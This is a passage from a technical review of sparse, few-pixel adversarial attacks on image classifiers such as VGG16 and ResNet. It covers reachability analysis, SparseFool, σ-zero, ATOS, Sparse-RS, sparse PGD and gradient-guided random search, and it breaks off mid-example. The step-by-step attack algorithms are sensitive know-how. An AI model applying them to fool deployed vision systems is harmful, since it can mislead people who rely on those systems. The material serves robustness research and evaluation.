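If the correct label trails at some corner, that corner is an attack. The method can also work backwards from a set of outputs to the colours that produce them, so it can find all the colours in the box that change the label.

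Cutting a shape requires knowing which corners share an edge, because the cut creates a new corner on every edge it crosses. The method stores this information in a face lattice, which records the shape's corners, edges and faces and which of them belong to which. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) used the same structure for feed-forward ReLU networks, and the 2021 paper extends it to convolutional networks.

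### A split with two neurons

A small example shows how the cuts work. Suppose that a pixel's blue value is fixed, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to its red and green values, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons receive

$$z_1 = u + v + 1, \qquad z_2 = u - v + 1$$

ReLU turns these into $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose the margin is $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 0.2$. With the original colour, $u$ and $v$ are zero, both neurons receive 1, and the margin is 0.8.

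The weighted sums turn the square of permitted colours into a diamond with corners at (−1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (1, −1), where the coordinates are $z_1$ and $z_2$. The first neuron's ReLU sets negative values of $z_1$ to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The line $z_1 = 0$ crosses two edges of the diamond, at (0, 2) and (0, 0), and cuts off a triangle on the left. Because $z_1$ is negative throughout this triangle, the ReLU flattens it onto the line segment between (0, 0) and (0, 2).

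The second neuron's ReLU cuts the rest of the diamond at $z_2 = 0$. The cut passes through the corner at (0, 0) and makes a new one at (2, 0). The part below the cut is another triangle, which ReLU flattens onto the line between (0, 0) and (2, 0). The result is two lines and a five-sided shape. Two neurons have four combinations of positive and negative inputs, but there are only three parts here because no permitted colour makes both inputs negative.

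| Change in red, green | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.3 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1.8 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.8 |
| −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.3 |
| 0, −1 (new corner) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.8 |
| −1, 0 (new corner) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.2 |
| 0, 1 (new corner) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.8 |

The label stays the same at all four original corners but changes at one of the new ones, where red is at its minimum and green is unchanged. An attacker who tried only the extreme colours would wrongly conclude that changing this pixel cannot change the label. Working backwards shows that the colours with a negative margin fill a four-sided region along the edge of the square, about 3% of its area. Random guessing would take about 33 tries on average to hit it.

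Max-pooling causes a cut wherever a different number in a block becomes the largest. Suppose that, as $u$ rises from 0 to 1, one number in a 2×2 block rises as $2u$, another falls as $1 - u$, and the other two stay at zero. The first two are equal at $u = 1/3$, so the method cuts there. The block outputs $1 - u$ below that point and $2u$ above it.

### Why the exact method needs a shortcut

The number of parts can grow very quickly. In three dimensions, $n$ flat cuts divide a space into at most

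$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$$

parts, which is 176 for ten cuts and about 167,000 for a hundred. In VGG16, one pixel affects a 3×3 patch in each of the first layer's 64 grids, or 576 neurons. Those alone could divide the box into as many as 32 million parts, and the second layer adds up to 1,600 more neurons. In practice most of the cuts miss the box when ε is small, but a wider range of colours meets more of them.

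Varying several pixels together is harder still. Two pixels have six colour values, so their box has 64 corners, and the box for five pixels has 32,768. This is a good reason to vary one pixel at a time. Proofs that cover several pixels at once use other methods.

Exact analysis of VGG16 is possible if the range is narrow enough. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applied exact and approximate methods to VGG16 and VGG19, starting from an attack on a picture of a bell pepper. For a small range around certain strengths of the attack, both methods proved in about a minute that VGG16 was robust. In a timing run on VGG19 with a range of $10^{-7}$, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took most of the time, as expected if splitting is the main difficulty.

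Verification tools have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 VGG16 problems, which range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. A proof that covers changes to every pixel must restrict each pixel to a limited range, since otherwise it would cover every possible image. The all-pixel results therefore don't give a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker needs when any valid colour is allowed.

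Yang and colleagues sped up their calculation by following all the splits only for the most sensitive neurons in each layer. They set the relaxation factor, which controls how selective the method is, to 0.01. The resulting set is an under-approximation, which means it leaves out some of the outputs that the network can produce. Yang (2022) explains this in *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, and Shaddadi uses the same label in *Veritex*, the later software tool.

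The fast version can therefore find attacks but cannot rule them out. If the set contains a wrong label, the attacker can confirm the attack by running the network once on the altered image. If the set contains no wrong label, one may still lie in one of the missing parts.

In the two-neuron example, a fast analysis that followed only the part where neither neuron receives a negative input would still reach the corner with the negative margin, but it would find only a third of the colours that change the label. In a network with thousands of such cuts, it could easily miss all such colours.

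### One pixel, calculated exactly

Before attacking VGG16, Yang and colleagues used the exact method on 100 CIFAR-10 images, varying one sensitive pixel in each. They call an image unsafe if some colour within the pixel's permitted range changes the label. The last two columns of the table assume that colour values run from 0 to 1 and that the original colour is not near either end. They show how far each channel can move on the usual 0–255 scale, and how many colours an ordinary image file could store within that range.

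| ε | Unsafe images | Images with no wrong label found | Largest change in whole levels | Colours in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 78 | 2 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 35 | 12 | 15,625 |
| 0.10 | 83 | 17 | 25 | 132,651 |
| 0.15 | 87 | 13 | 38 | 456,533 |

Most of the increase in unsafe images occurs at the smaller ranges. Widening the range from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 43 unsafe images, while widening it from 0.10 to 0.15 adds only four. For many of these images, a modest change to a well-chosen pixel is as effective as a large one.

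When the calculation finished without finding a wrong label, it proved that no permitted change to that pixel would produce one. This is a stronger result than a failed search, but it doesn't prove that the image resists every one-pixel attack, because it covers only one of the image's 1,024 pixels and a limited range of colours.

The calculation also treats colour as continuous, but image files store it in whole-number levels. For some unsafe images, the only colours that change the label may fall between two levels, and rounding could restore the correct label. At ε = 0.01, an attacker who needs a storable colour could test all 125 of them.

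These rates are much higher than those of the one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues let their search choose any pixel and any colour, yet it fooled their three networks on only 23% to 35% of correctly labelled images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. Yang's group fooled its own network on 65% of images by changing one preselected pixel by about 12 levels per channel. The changes were even smaller if the colour values span a range wider than 0 to 1, as they often do after normalisation.

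The gap probably arose because the CIFAR-10 network in the reachability study was unusually easy to fool, or because its 100 images were unusually easy to attack. Differential evolution may also have missed some attacks, but that probably can't explain a gap this large, since it had far more freedom in what it could change. Either way, the share of images that one pixel can flip varies widely even among 32×32 images.

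### Adding one pixel after another

To attack with several pixels, Yang and colleagues ran the fast version in a loop. It calculates the reachable set for one pixel and checks for a wrong label. If there is none, it sets the pixel to the colour whose output is nearest the decision boundary, where the correct class and another class have equal scores. It keeps that colour and repeats the process with the next pixel until the label changes.

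Suppose an image starts with a margin of 2.0, and the attack changes four pixels, reducing the margin to 1.5, 1.1, 0.4 and finally −0.1. Two other pixels might lower the margin by 1.2 and 0.9, which together would also be enough to make it negative. The loop picks its first pixel without checking for such pairs, so its count of four is only an upper bound on the minimum.

The loop chooses colours better than the earlier greedy search because it can use the reachable set to pick the most damaging colour. But it still adds pixels one by one, so it can miss pairs of pixels that work only together.

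Yang and colleagues ran this attack on 400 CIFAR-10 images and on 200 images with VGG16, with ε = 1. They plot the number of changed pixels but give no averages or medians in the text. From the plot, they conclude that VGG16 needed more changed pixels.

### Whether size and depth explain the difference

The experiment shows that this search, with these settings, had to change more pixels to fool VGG16. Each successful attack also gives an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels needed for that image, provided the altered colours are valid. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the difference, because no run changed only the image size or only the depth.

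The two networks also differ in how many classes they have and how they were trained. VGG16 has 1,000 classes, which should make it easier to fool and may have hidden part of any effect of image size. The differences in training could have shifted the result in either direction, depending on how confident each network was about the attacked images.

Depth is a weaker explanation than image size. Su and colleagues fooled a VGG16 on 31.4% of 32×32 images by changing one pixel, so 16 layers alone do not prevent a one-pixel attack. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* remarks that deep networks "seem to be more robust" than shallow ones, but it also found that VGG19, which has three more layers than VGG16, was not robust on the bell pepper image at 98% or more of the attack's full strength. One image and one attack cannot settle whether depth helps, and experiments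 that hold image size fixed test depth better.

The choice of CIFAR-10 network may also have contributed to the gap. If altering one preselected pixel can change the network's prediction for most images, almost any other network will seem resistant by comparison. The gap would probably have been smaller with one of the CIFAR-10 networks from the one-pixel study, even with the same image sizes and the same VGG16.

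The attack also may not have been equally strong on both networks. Yang and colleagues do not state what scale the pixel values were on when ε = 1, or whether they clipped values that left the valid range. On a 0–1 scale, a change of 1 can turn black into white. But software for ImageNet networks often divides the colour values by their standard deviation, which makes a change of 1 equal to only about 57 of the 255 levels. If the CIFAR-10 network used the first scale and VGG16 the second, the attack on VGG16 could change each pixel much less and would need more pixels for that reason alone.

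Without clipping, some of the altered pixels may not have been real colours, and those successes would not bound the minimum pixel count.

Even with matching scales, the search may work better on the smaller network. The best few pixels are harder to find in a larger image. Calculating a reachable set takes about 25 seconds per pixel on VGG16, compared with 2 on the CIFAR-10 network, so doing this for every pixel would be slow. The fast version may also miss more on VGG16, because each additional layer adds splits that it does not fully follow.

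A higher count from the search does not imply a higher minimum either. Suppose the true minimum is two pixels for both images. If the search finds a three-pixel attack on the CIFAR-10 image and a ten-pixel attack on the VGG16 image, VGG16 will wrongly look more resistant.

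## Gradient attacks that look for the fewest pixels

The searches described so far either fixed the number of pixels in advance or added pixels until the label changed. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to consider all the pixels at once and look for the smallest set that changes the label. These attacks come closest to measuring the minimum pixel count on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their counts are only upper bounds, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

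### Why the count is hard to minimise

When the effects of pixels interact, choosing the strongest ones first may not give the smallest set. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) note in *SparseFool* that finding the smallest set is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

The gradient of the number of changed colour values is zero almost everywhere, so an attack can't use it to choose which change to remove. Suppose an attack has raised three colour values by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. Reducing the last change to 0.005 leaves the count at three, and only setting it to exactly zero brings the count down to two.

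The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, uses the gradient to score pairs of possible changes and makes the changes in the best-scoring pairs. If each change affects a single colour value, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs and a 224×224 image has 11 billion, which is why Modas and colleagues did not run JSMA on ImageNet.

Another approach is to minimise the total amount of change, known as the $\ell_1$ distance, which has a useful slope. This tends to change few colour values, because a given amount of change lowers the margin most when it all goes into the colour value with the steepest slope. The attack needs a second value only when the first reaches the end of its range.

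### How SparseFool works

SparseFool minimises the total change and treats the decision boundary as flat near the image. It works on single colour values, as follows:

1. Run DeepFool, an older attack that makes small changes all over the image, to find a point $x_B$ just across the boundary.
2. Replace the boundary with a flat plane through $x_B$. The weights $w$ that define the plane's direction are the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score.
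3. Pick the colour value $d$ with the largest weight, ignoring sign, and change it by exactly enough to reach the plane:

$$r_d = \frac{|w^\top (x - x_B)|}{|w_d|}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_d)$$

4. Clip the new value to the valid range. If the image still falls short of the plane, exclude this colour value and return to step 3.
5. Run the network on the result. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 with the altered image.

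Step 5 is necessary because real boundaries are only roughly flat, and a large change to a few values can move the image to a region where the plane approximates the boundary poorly. To reduce the number of rounds, SparseFool can aim for a point beyond the boundary, $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$ with $\lambda \geq 1$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack faster and more reliable, but it changes more pixels.

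Suppose an image has to gain 3.0 to reach the plane. One colour value is at 0.95 and has a weight of 5, and another is at 0.20 and has a weight of 4. SparseFool starts with the first, which would have to rise by 0.6 to 1.55. Clipping stops it at 1, so the gain is only 0.25. The attack then raises the second value by about 0.69 to gain the remaining 2.75. It changes two values, although raising the second to 0.95 alone would have been enough.

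SparseFool's solution has a slightly smaller total change, 0.74 against 0.75, but changes twice as many colour values. SparseFool ranks values by weight alone, whereas an attack that minimises the count should also take into account how far each value can move.

### Why clipping matters

Without step 4, the attack in the example would set the first value to 1.55 and stop. Clipping the finished image would then leave the attack with only 0.25 of the 3.0 it needed.

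Modas and colleagues observed this problem with $\ell_1$-DeepFool, a version of DeepFool that minimises the total change but ignores the valid range of pixel values. On the ImageNet version of VGG16, it fooled the network on almost 100% of images by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. When they clipped the results to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping in every round of the attack did not help either.

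SparseFool, which uses only valid colours, changes a median of about 90 pixels on the same network. An attack that allows invalid colours can therefore make the network look several times more fragile than it is.

An attack's success also depends on how it enforces the limits. When Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each colour value, enforcing the cap at every step gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished attack. Their method finds the closest permitted set of changes at each step, so any budget that can't be spent on a capped value can go to the others.

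### Eight times as many pixels in an image 49 times as large

Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4,000 ImageNet images. It changed the label of every image on all six networks below. They report the median share of pixels changed. The last column converts those shares to pixel counts, assuming the usual input size for each network.

| Dataset | Network | Input size | Median share changed | Median pixels changed |
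|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 32×32 | 1.07% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 32×32 | 1.27% | 13 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 224×224 | 0.18% | 90 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 224×224 | 0.23% | 115 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 224×224 | 0.29% | 146 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 299×299 | 0.14% | 125 |

SparseFool changes colour values one by one, but the published shares seem to refer to pixels. The two CIFAR-10 shares correspond to whole numbers of pixels, 11 and 13, and three others in the paper correspond to 23, 25 and 40. If the shares referred to colour values, all five counts would be multiples of three, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

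The median number of pixels changed rises from 11 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 to 90 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. This is about an eightfold increase, but the ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, so the share of pixels changed falls to about a sixth. The increase is much closer to the sevenfold increase in image width, which matches one theoretical prediction. Other pairs of networks with 32×32 and 224×224 inputs give ratios from 7 to 13.

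This comparison is calculated from the published tables, and the attack settings may not match. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 but give no value for the main ImageNet runs. If they used a lower value there, SparseFool would have changed fewer pixels on ImageNet, and the ratio at equal settings would be higher than eight. Both runs also include images that the network mislabelled before the attack. There were probably more of these on ImageNet, where VGG-16 is 71.6% accurate, than on CIFAR-10, where VGG-19 is 92.7% accurate. They are probably easier to attack, so they may have lowered the ImageNet median.

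Depth does not explain the eightfold rise, because VGG-19 is nominally deeper than VGG-16. Among the three networks with 224×224 inputs, the count rises with depth, from 90 pixels for VGG-16 to 115 for ResNet-101 and 146 for DenseNet-161. VGG-16 is also the least accurate of the three, but the other two are almost equally accurate, at 77.4% and 77.7%. The gap between those two could come from depth or from their different designs.

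Training can make a difference of similar size. Modas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images with small changes to every pixel. To fool it, SparseFool had to change 2.44% of an image's pixels, or 25, compared with 13 for the ordinary ResNet-18 on images of the same size.

### How far SparseFool overestimates the minimum

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with the one-pixel attack by starting the one-pixel attack with a budget of one pixel and raising the budget until the label changed. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the one-pixel attack needed a median of 0.15% of the pixels for VGG-19 and 0.2% for ResNet-18, or about 1.5 and 2 pixels. SparseFool changed 11 and 13 pixels, about seven times as many as necessary, and JSMA changed 23 and 40.

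If SparseFool overestimates by the same factor on ImageNet, about 13 pixels would be enough for half of the images on VGG-16, and the eightfold ratio would still hold. But the factor could well differ there, and the researchers thought the one-pixel attack would take too much computation to run on ImageNet.

On MNIST, the one-pixel attack needed a median of 74 pixels, while SparseFool needed only 13. The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which has to find every position and colour together, so the search gets harder with each added pixel. This makes it a good way to measure the minimum when one or two pixels are enough, but a poor way when a dozen are needed.

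Another experiment in the paper suggests why SparseFool changes so many pixels. The researchers tested it against ResNet-101 on 100 ImageNet images and limited how far it could change each colour value. Raising the limit from about 25 levels to the full 255 hardly reduced the number of pixels it changed. An attack that pushed each pixel as far as possible should need fewer pixels when the range is ten times as wide, so SparseFool probably makes many moderate changes when a few large ones would be enough.

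Random changes also succeeded surprisingly often. Setting randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, with the number of changes in each colour channel equal to SparseFool's median, fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of images and Inception-v3 on 9.6%. An attack that chose the values carefully would probably need far fewer changes on those images.

### Replacing the count with a smooth curve

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, keep the count as the goal but replace it with a smooth approximation. If $\delta_i$ is the change to colour value $i$, the approximate count is

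$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Unlike the true count, the sum has a useful gradient, so the attack can use it to reduce the sum step by step.

The attack, called σ-zero, minimises the sum of this approximate count, divided by the number of colour values, and a penalty for failing to change the label. The penalty is the margin plus one while the label is correct, and zero once it is wrong. Because the scaled count is always below one, any image that fools the network has a lower total than any image that does not. The attack therefore lowers the margin until the label changes, then removes changes until the correct label returns, and repeats.

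At each step, σ-zero divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the step size does not depend on the size of the image. It clips the changed image to valid colours, then sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the classifier's label is wrong and falls when it is correct. The attack keeps the smallest successful set of changes from 1,000 steps.

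The threshold is essential. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, the full method changed a median of 32 of the image's 3,072 colour values. Without the threshold, it changed 3,070, because the smooth count alone made most changes tiny without removing them.

On ordinary networks, σ-zero changed a median of five colour values on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, and the ImageNet network was ResNet-18. Five colour values lie in two to five pixels, so changing five pixels was enough to fool the network on at least half of the images in each dataset. SparseFool's ImageNet medians were 90 pixels or more, though on other networks.

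The equal medians understate the growth from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because Cinà and colleagues count zero changes for any image that the network already mislabels. They list accuracies of 94.78% for the CIFAR-10 network and 76.52% for the ImageNet one. The CIFAR-10 median therefore falls at about the 47th percentile of correctly labelled images, and the ImageNet median at about the 35th.

The share of zeros on ImageNet may be even larger, because two other ImageNet networks in the study have a median of zero, which should be impossible at their listed accuracies of 56% and 64%. But σ-zero fooled ResNet-18 on 82.6% of all images by changing 24 colour values or fewer, so the median for correctly labelled images must lie between 5 and 24, and the ratio without the zeros is at most about five.

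The σ-zero results show little sign that a weaker search on large images also distorts the ratio. With 100 steps, the medians were 9 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, and increasing the steps to 1,000 roughly halved both.

Scionis and colleagues later built combinations of attacks, repeatedly adding whichever one improved the result most for the computation it used. In their best combination for the $\ell_0$ distance, σ-zero and its variants accounted for 8,500 of the 12,000 passes through the network. A smaller version with 4,000 passes came within 2% of the best result from all the attacks together on new ImageNet networks, but fell 3% to 7.5% short on new CIFAR-10 networks. More searching therefore helped less on the large images, though all the attacks may share a weakness there. The study measures robust accuracy across a range of distances and gives no median counts, so it provides no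 new ratio.

### Counting pixels or colour values

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) equates a budget of 120 CIFAR-10 pixels with 360 colour values. But an attack that minimises the number of colour values it changes often alters only one channel of a pixel, so dividing that number by three underestimates how many pixels it changed.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, report both counts. Their attack, ATOS, has a version for each. The pixel version charges each pixel

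$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{r^2 + g^2 + b^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the changes to its three channels. Once one channel has changed a lot, changing the other two costs almost nothing. The width $s$ starts large, so that the charge varies smoothly, and halves in each of ten stages until the sum is close to a true count. ATOS then rounds the colours to whole levels, so its successes are valid images that an ordinary file can store.

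On CIFAR-10, the pixel version changed 18 colour values in 6 pixels, while the colour-value version changed 14 values in 10 pixels. On ImageNet with the 152-layer ResNet, the pixel version changed 98 pixels, about 16 times as many as on CIFAR-10.

The table compares these results with those of other attacks. All the networks are ordinary, and the ratios are calculated from the published counts. The counts from Modas and colleagues and from Cinà and colleagues are medians, while Heshmati and colleagues do not say whether theirs are medians or means.

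| Study and networks | Attack | Unit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues: VGG-19, VGG-16 | SparseFool | pixels | 11 | 90 | 8 |
| Cinà and colleagues: WideResNet-28-10, ResNet-18 | σ-zero | colour values | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Same | BBadv | colour values | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Same | FMN | colour values | 7 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Same | EAD | colour values | 126 | 460 | 3.7 |
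| Heshmati and colleagues: small network, ResNet-152 | ATOS, pixel version | pixels | 6 | 98 | 16 |
| Same | ATOS, colour-value version | colour values | 14 | 141 | 10 |
| Same | GSA-SCAD | colour values | 21 | 548 | 26 |
| Same | PGD-$\ell_0$ | pixels | 7 | 393 | 56 |

BBadv starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original image. FMN repeatedly adjusts the amount of change it allows, and EAD penalises the total change. GSA-SCAD starts by changing the whole image and gradually removes changes. PGD-$\ell_0$ keeps only the most strongly altered pixels, up to a fixed number, and doesn't search for the fewest.

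For the same two networks, the ratio of pixels needed on ImageNet to pixels needed on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. ATOS and PGD-$\ell_0$ differ by one pixel on CIFAR-10, but PGD-$\ell_0$ needs four times as many pixels as ATOS on ImageNet. Its ratio of 56 exceeds the 49-fold growth in image size. At least some of the growth in pixel counts therefore comes from searches that work less well on large images.

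On a second ImageNet network, a vision transformer, ATOS changed 211 pixels and PGD-$\ell_0$ changed only 170, so even ATOS's count of 98 for ResNet-152 may be well above the minimum.

The number of classes may also contribute to the increase in pixels needed from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. When Heshmati and colleagues targeted the least likely class, the pixel version of ATOS needed 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 396 on ImageNet, a 25-fold increase. The increase was 16-fold when any wrong class counted as a success. The least likely of 1,000 classes is probably harder to reach than the least likely of ten.

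The choice of networks may explain much of the gap between σ-zero's ratio of 1 and ATOS's ratios of 10 and 16. Cinà and colleagues used a deeper, more accurate network for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, whereas Heshmati and colleagues used a small CIFAR-10 network that is 79.5% accurate and a 152-layer ImageNet network that is 82.7% accurate. Heshmati and colleagues also attacked only correctly labelled images, which removes the zeros that lowered σ-zero's ImageNet median. Image size grew by about the same factor in both studies, so it cannot explain the difference between their ratios.

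## The strongest attacks at a fixed pixel budget

Attacks such as σ-zero search for the smallest change that alters each image's label. Other attacks search for any change that alters the label within a fixed budget of $k$ pixels. This is easier because the attack can use all $k$ pixels without having to identify unnecessary ones. The usual measure is robust accuracy.

If a 20-pixel attack leaves a network with a robust accuracy of 17%, then for each of the other 83% of images, the network either mislabelled it from the start or can be fooled with 20 pixels or fewer. The figure doesn't show how many pixels each image needs. The attack changes 20 pixels even when one would do, so an image that needs one counts the same as an image that needs 20. An image that the network still labels correctly may need 21 pixels or 2,000, or the search may have missed a set of 20 that works.

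Testing several budgets gives more detail than testing one, and Scionis and colleagues argue that evaluations should report the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests a binary search on the budget for each image. For budgets up to 100 pixels, the attacker tries 50 first, then 25 if that works or 75 if it fails, and narrows the budget to a single number after about seven runs. That number is only an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels needed, since a random search can fail with 12 pixels and then succeed with 10.

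### Random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, introduced a black-box attack that works by trial and error. It starts by changing $k$ random pixels, giving each one a random corner colour, which means that red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on. There are eight such colours, including black and white. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours.
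2. Change the same number of other pixels, chosen at random, to random corner colours.
3. Run the network. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

Sparse-RS replaces many pixels at once in its early swaps and only one or two in later ones. Unlike the greedy search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, it can drop a pixel that turns out to be useless.

Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% for a VGG-16 and 4.2% for a ResNet-50. With 150 pixels, it fooled the VGG-16 on every image the network had classified correctly, using 25 queries or fewer for half of them.

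These results show that VGG-16 is less resistant to few-pixel attacks than it seemed. SparseFool changed a median of 90 pixels on an ImageNet VGG-16, yet 50 are enough for almost every image. The VGG-16 that Croce and colleagues attacked differs in having batch normalisation, but they also ran SparseFool on it. With a budget of 50 colour values, SparseFool reduced the network's robust accuracy to 56.4%, compared with 7.2% for Sparse-RS.

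### Gradient steps on positions and colours

A white-box attack should be able to do better than random swaps, but the budget makes the gradient awkward to use. A pixel is either changed or not, with nothing in between for a gradient step to adjust. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, get around this by storing two things for every pixel in the image: a new colour and a score. The $k$ pixels with the highest scores take their new colours, and the rest keep their original ones. Each step of the attack, called sparse PGD, works as follows:

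1. Run the network and compute the gradient.
2. Move the stored colours by a fixed amount in the direction that should make the network's answer worse, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Raise the scores of pixels whose stored colours should do damage, and lower the scores of the others.
4. Select the $k$ highest scores again.

A small change in the scores usually leaves the same $k$ pixels with the highest scores, so the attack can get stuck. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the classifier still labels the image correctly, the attack replaces all the scores with random ones.

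Zhong and Liu measured the effect of each part of the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 20 pixels. An older gradient attack, PGD-$\ell_0$, left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Storing colours and positions separately weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%, but adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random restarts lowered it further to 18.1%.

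Sparse PGD has two versions. One updates the colours of only the $k$ selected pixels, while the other updates the colours of all pixels, so that a pixel already has a damaging colour when the attack selects it. Neither version is stronger on every network, and Sparse-RS beats both on some. Zhong and Liu therefore combined all three attacks into sparse-AutoAttack, which became the standard test for few-pixel robustness. It runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations and counts an image as fooled if any attack succeeds.

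### Why a gradient misjudges a full pixel change

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes sparse PGD's failures to its reliance on the gradient. The slopes of the margin can change as a pixel's colour changes, and Lemma 1 proves that the gradient's prediction for a full pixel change is off by at most $\lambda C/2$.

The proof adds up the error along the way. Since $\lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the slopes can change, after a fraction $t$ of a change $v$ they differ from the original ones by at most $\lambda t \lVert v \rVert$. Over the whole move, this gives

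$$|\Delta m - \langle g, v\rangle| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lambda\, t\, \lVert v\rVert^2\, dt \;=\; \frac{\lambda \lVert v\rVert^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

where $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin and $\langle g, v\rangle$ is the gradient's prediction. The last step holds because none of the pixel's $C$ colour values can move by more than 1.

The prediction grows in proportion to the change in a value, but the bound on its error grows with the square of that change. Attacks that alter the whole image typically change each value by at most 8/255. Changing a value by the full range instead makes the prediction about 32 times as large and the error bound about 1,000 times as large.

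For example, suppose the margin's slope with respect to a grey pixel's brightness is −0.6 at the original value and rises by 1.5 for each unit of extra brightness. Going by the initial slope alone, brightening the pixel by 0.03 should lower the margin by 0.018, which is close to the true drop of 0.017. Brightening it by 1 should lower the margin by 0.6, but the curvature adds 0.75, so the margin rises by 0.15. An attack that relied only on the gradient to make this larger change would make the image harder to misclassify.

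Such mistakes are common in real networks. The paper compared predicted and true changes after 1,000 steps of a search. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist whole-image attacks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. In one ImageNet ResNet-18, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. These measurements cover only images on which the search had not yet fooled the network, so the gradient may be a better guide on easier images.

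### Gradient-guided Random Search

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), is a random search like Sparse-RS, but it uses the gradient to propose swaps, though not to evaluate them. It starts with $k$ random pixels in random colours and uses a rule to choose each part of a swap.

To choose which pixels to add, GRS uses the gradient to predict the largest drop in margin that any valid colour could produce at each unchanged pixel. It converts each prediction to a score $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average, and draws pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/4}$. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is therefore only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. With $e^z$, it would be 55 times as likely, and the search would keep returning to a few pixels whose predictions are often wrong. On the two ImageNet networks used for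 tuning, $e^z$ weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy at 50 pixels from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

**Dropping pixels.** GRS also estimates how much each changed pixel contributes, and tends to restore those that contribute least. These estimates are more reliable than those for added pixels. On the ImageNet networks, their rank correlation with the true contributions was 0.43 to 0.65, compared with −0.17 to 0.12 for added pixels. GRS therefore follows this ranking more closely, dividing by 1 instead of 4.

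GRS gives each new pixel the corner colour given by the signs of the gradient, as the best attack on a linear network does. This was the best of the eight corners 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet and 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. GRS never adjusts the colour afterwards, so it could miss a pixel that works only at an intermediate colour. However, a version that spent a quarter of its steps adjusting colours was no stronger.

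GRS runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the true margin falls. After rejecting a swap, it does not propose any of the same pixels again until it accepts another swap or runs out of other pixels to try.

Suppose the budget is three pixels, the margin is 0.40, and the contributions of the changed pixels A, B and C, as estimated from the gradient, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. GRS restores C with a probability of about 77%, B with 16% and A with 7%. In this example, it restores C.

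To replace C, it draws pixel D, which has colour values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and slopes of −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The signs suggest raising red and blue to 1 and lowering green to 0, which turns the pixel magenta. The predicted drop in the margin is

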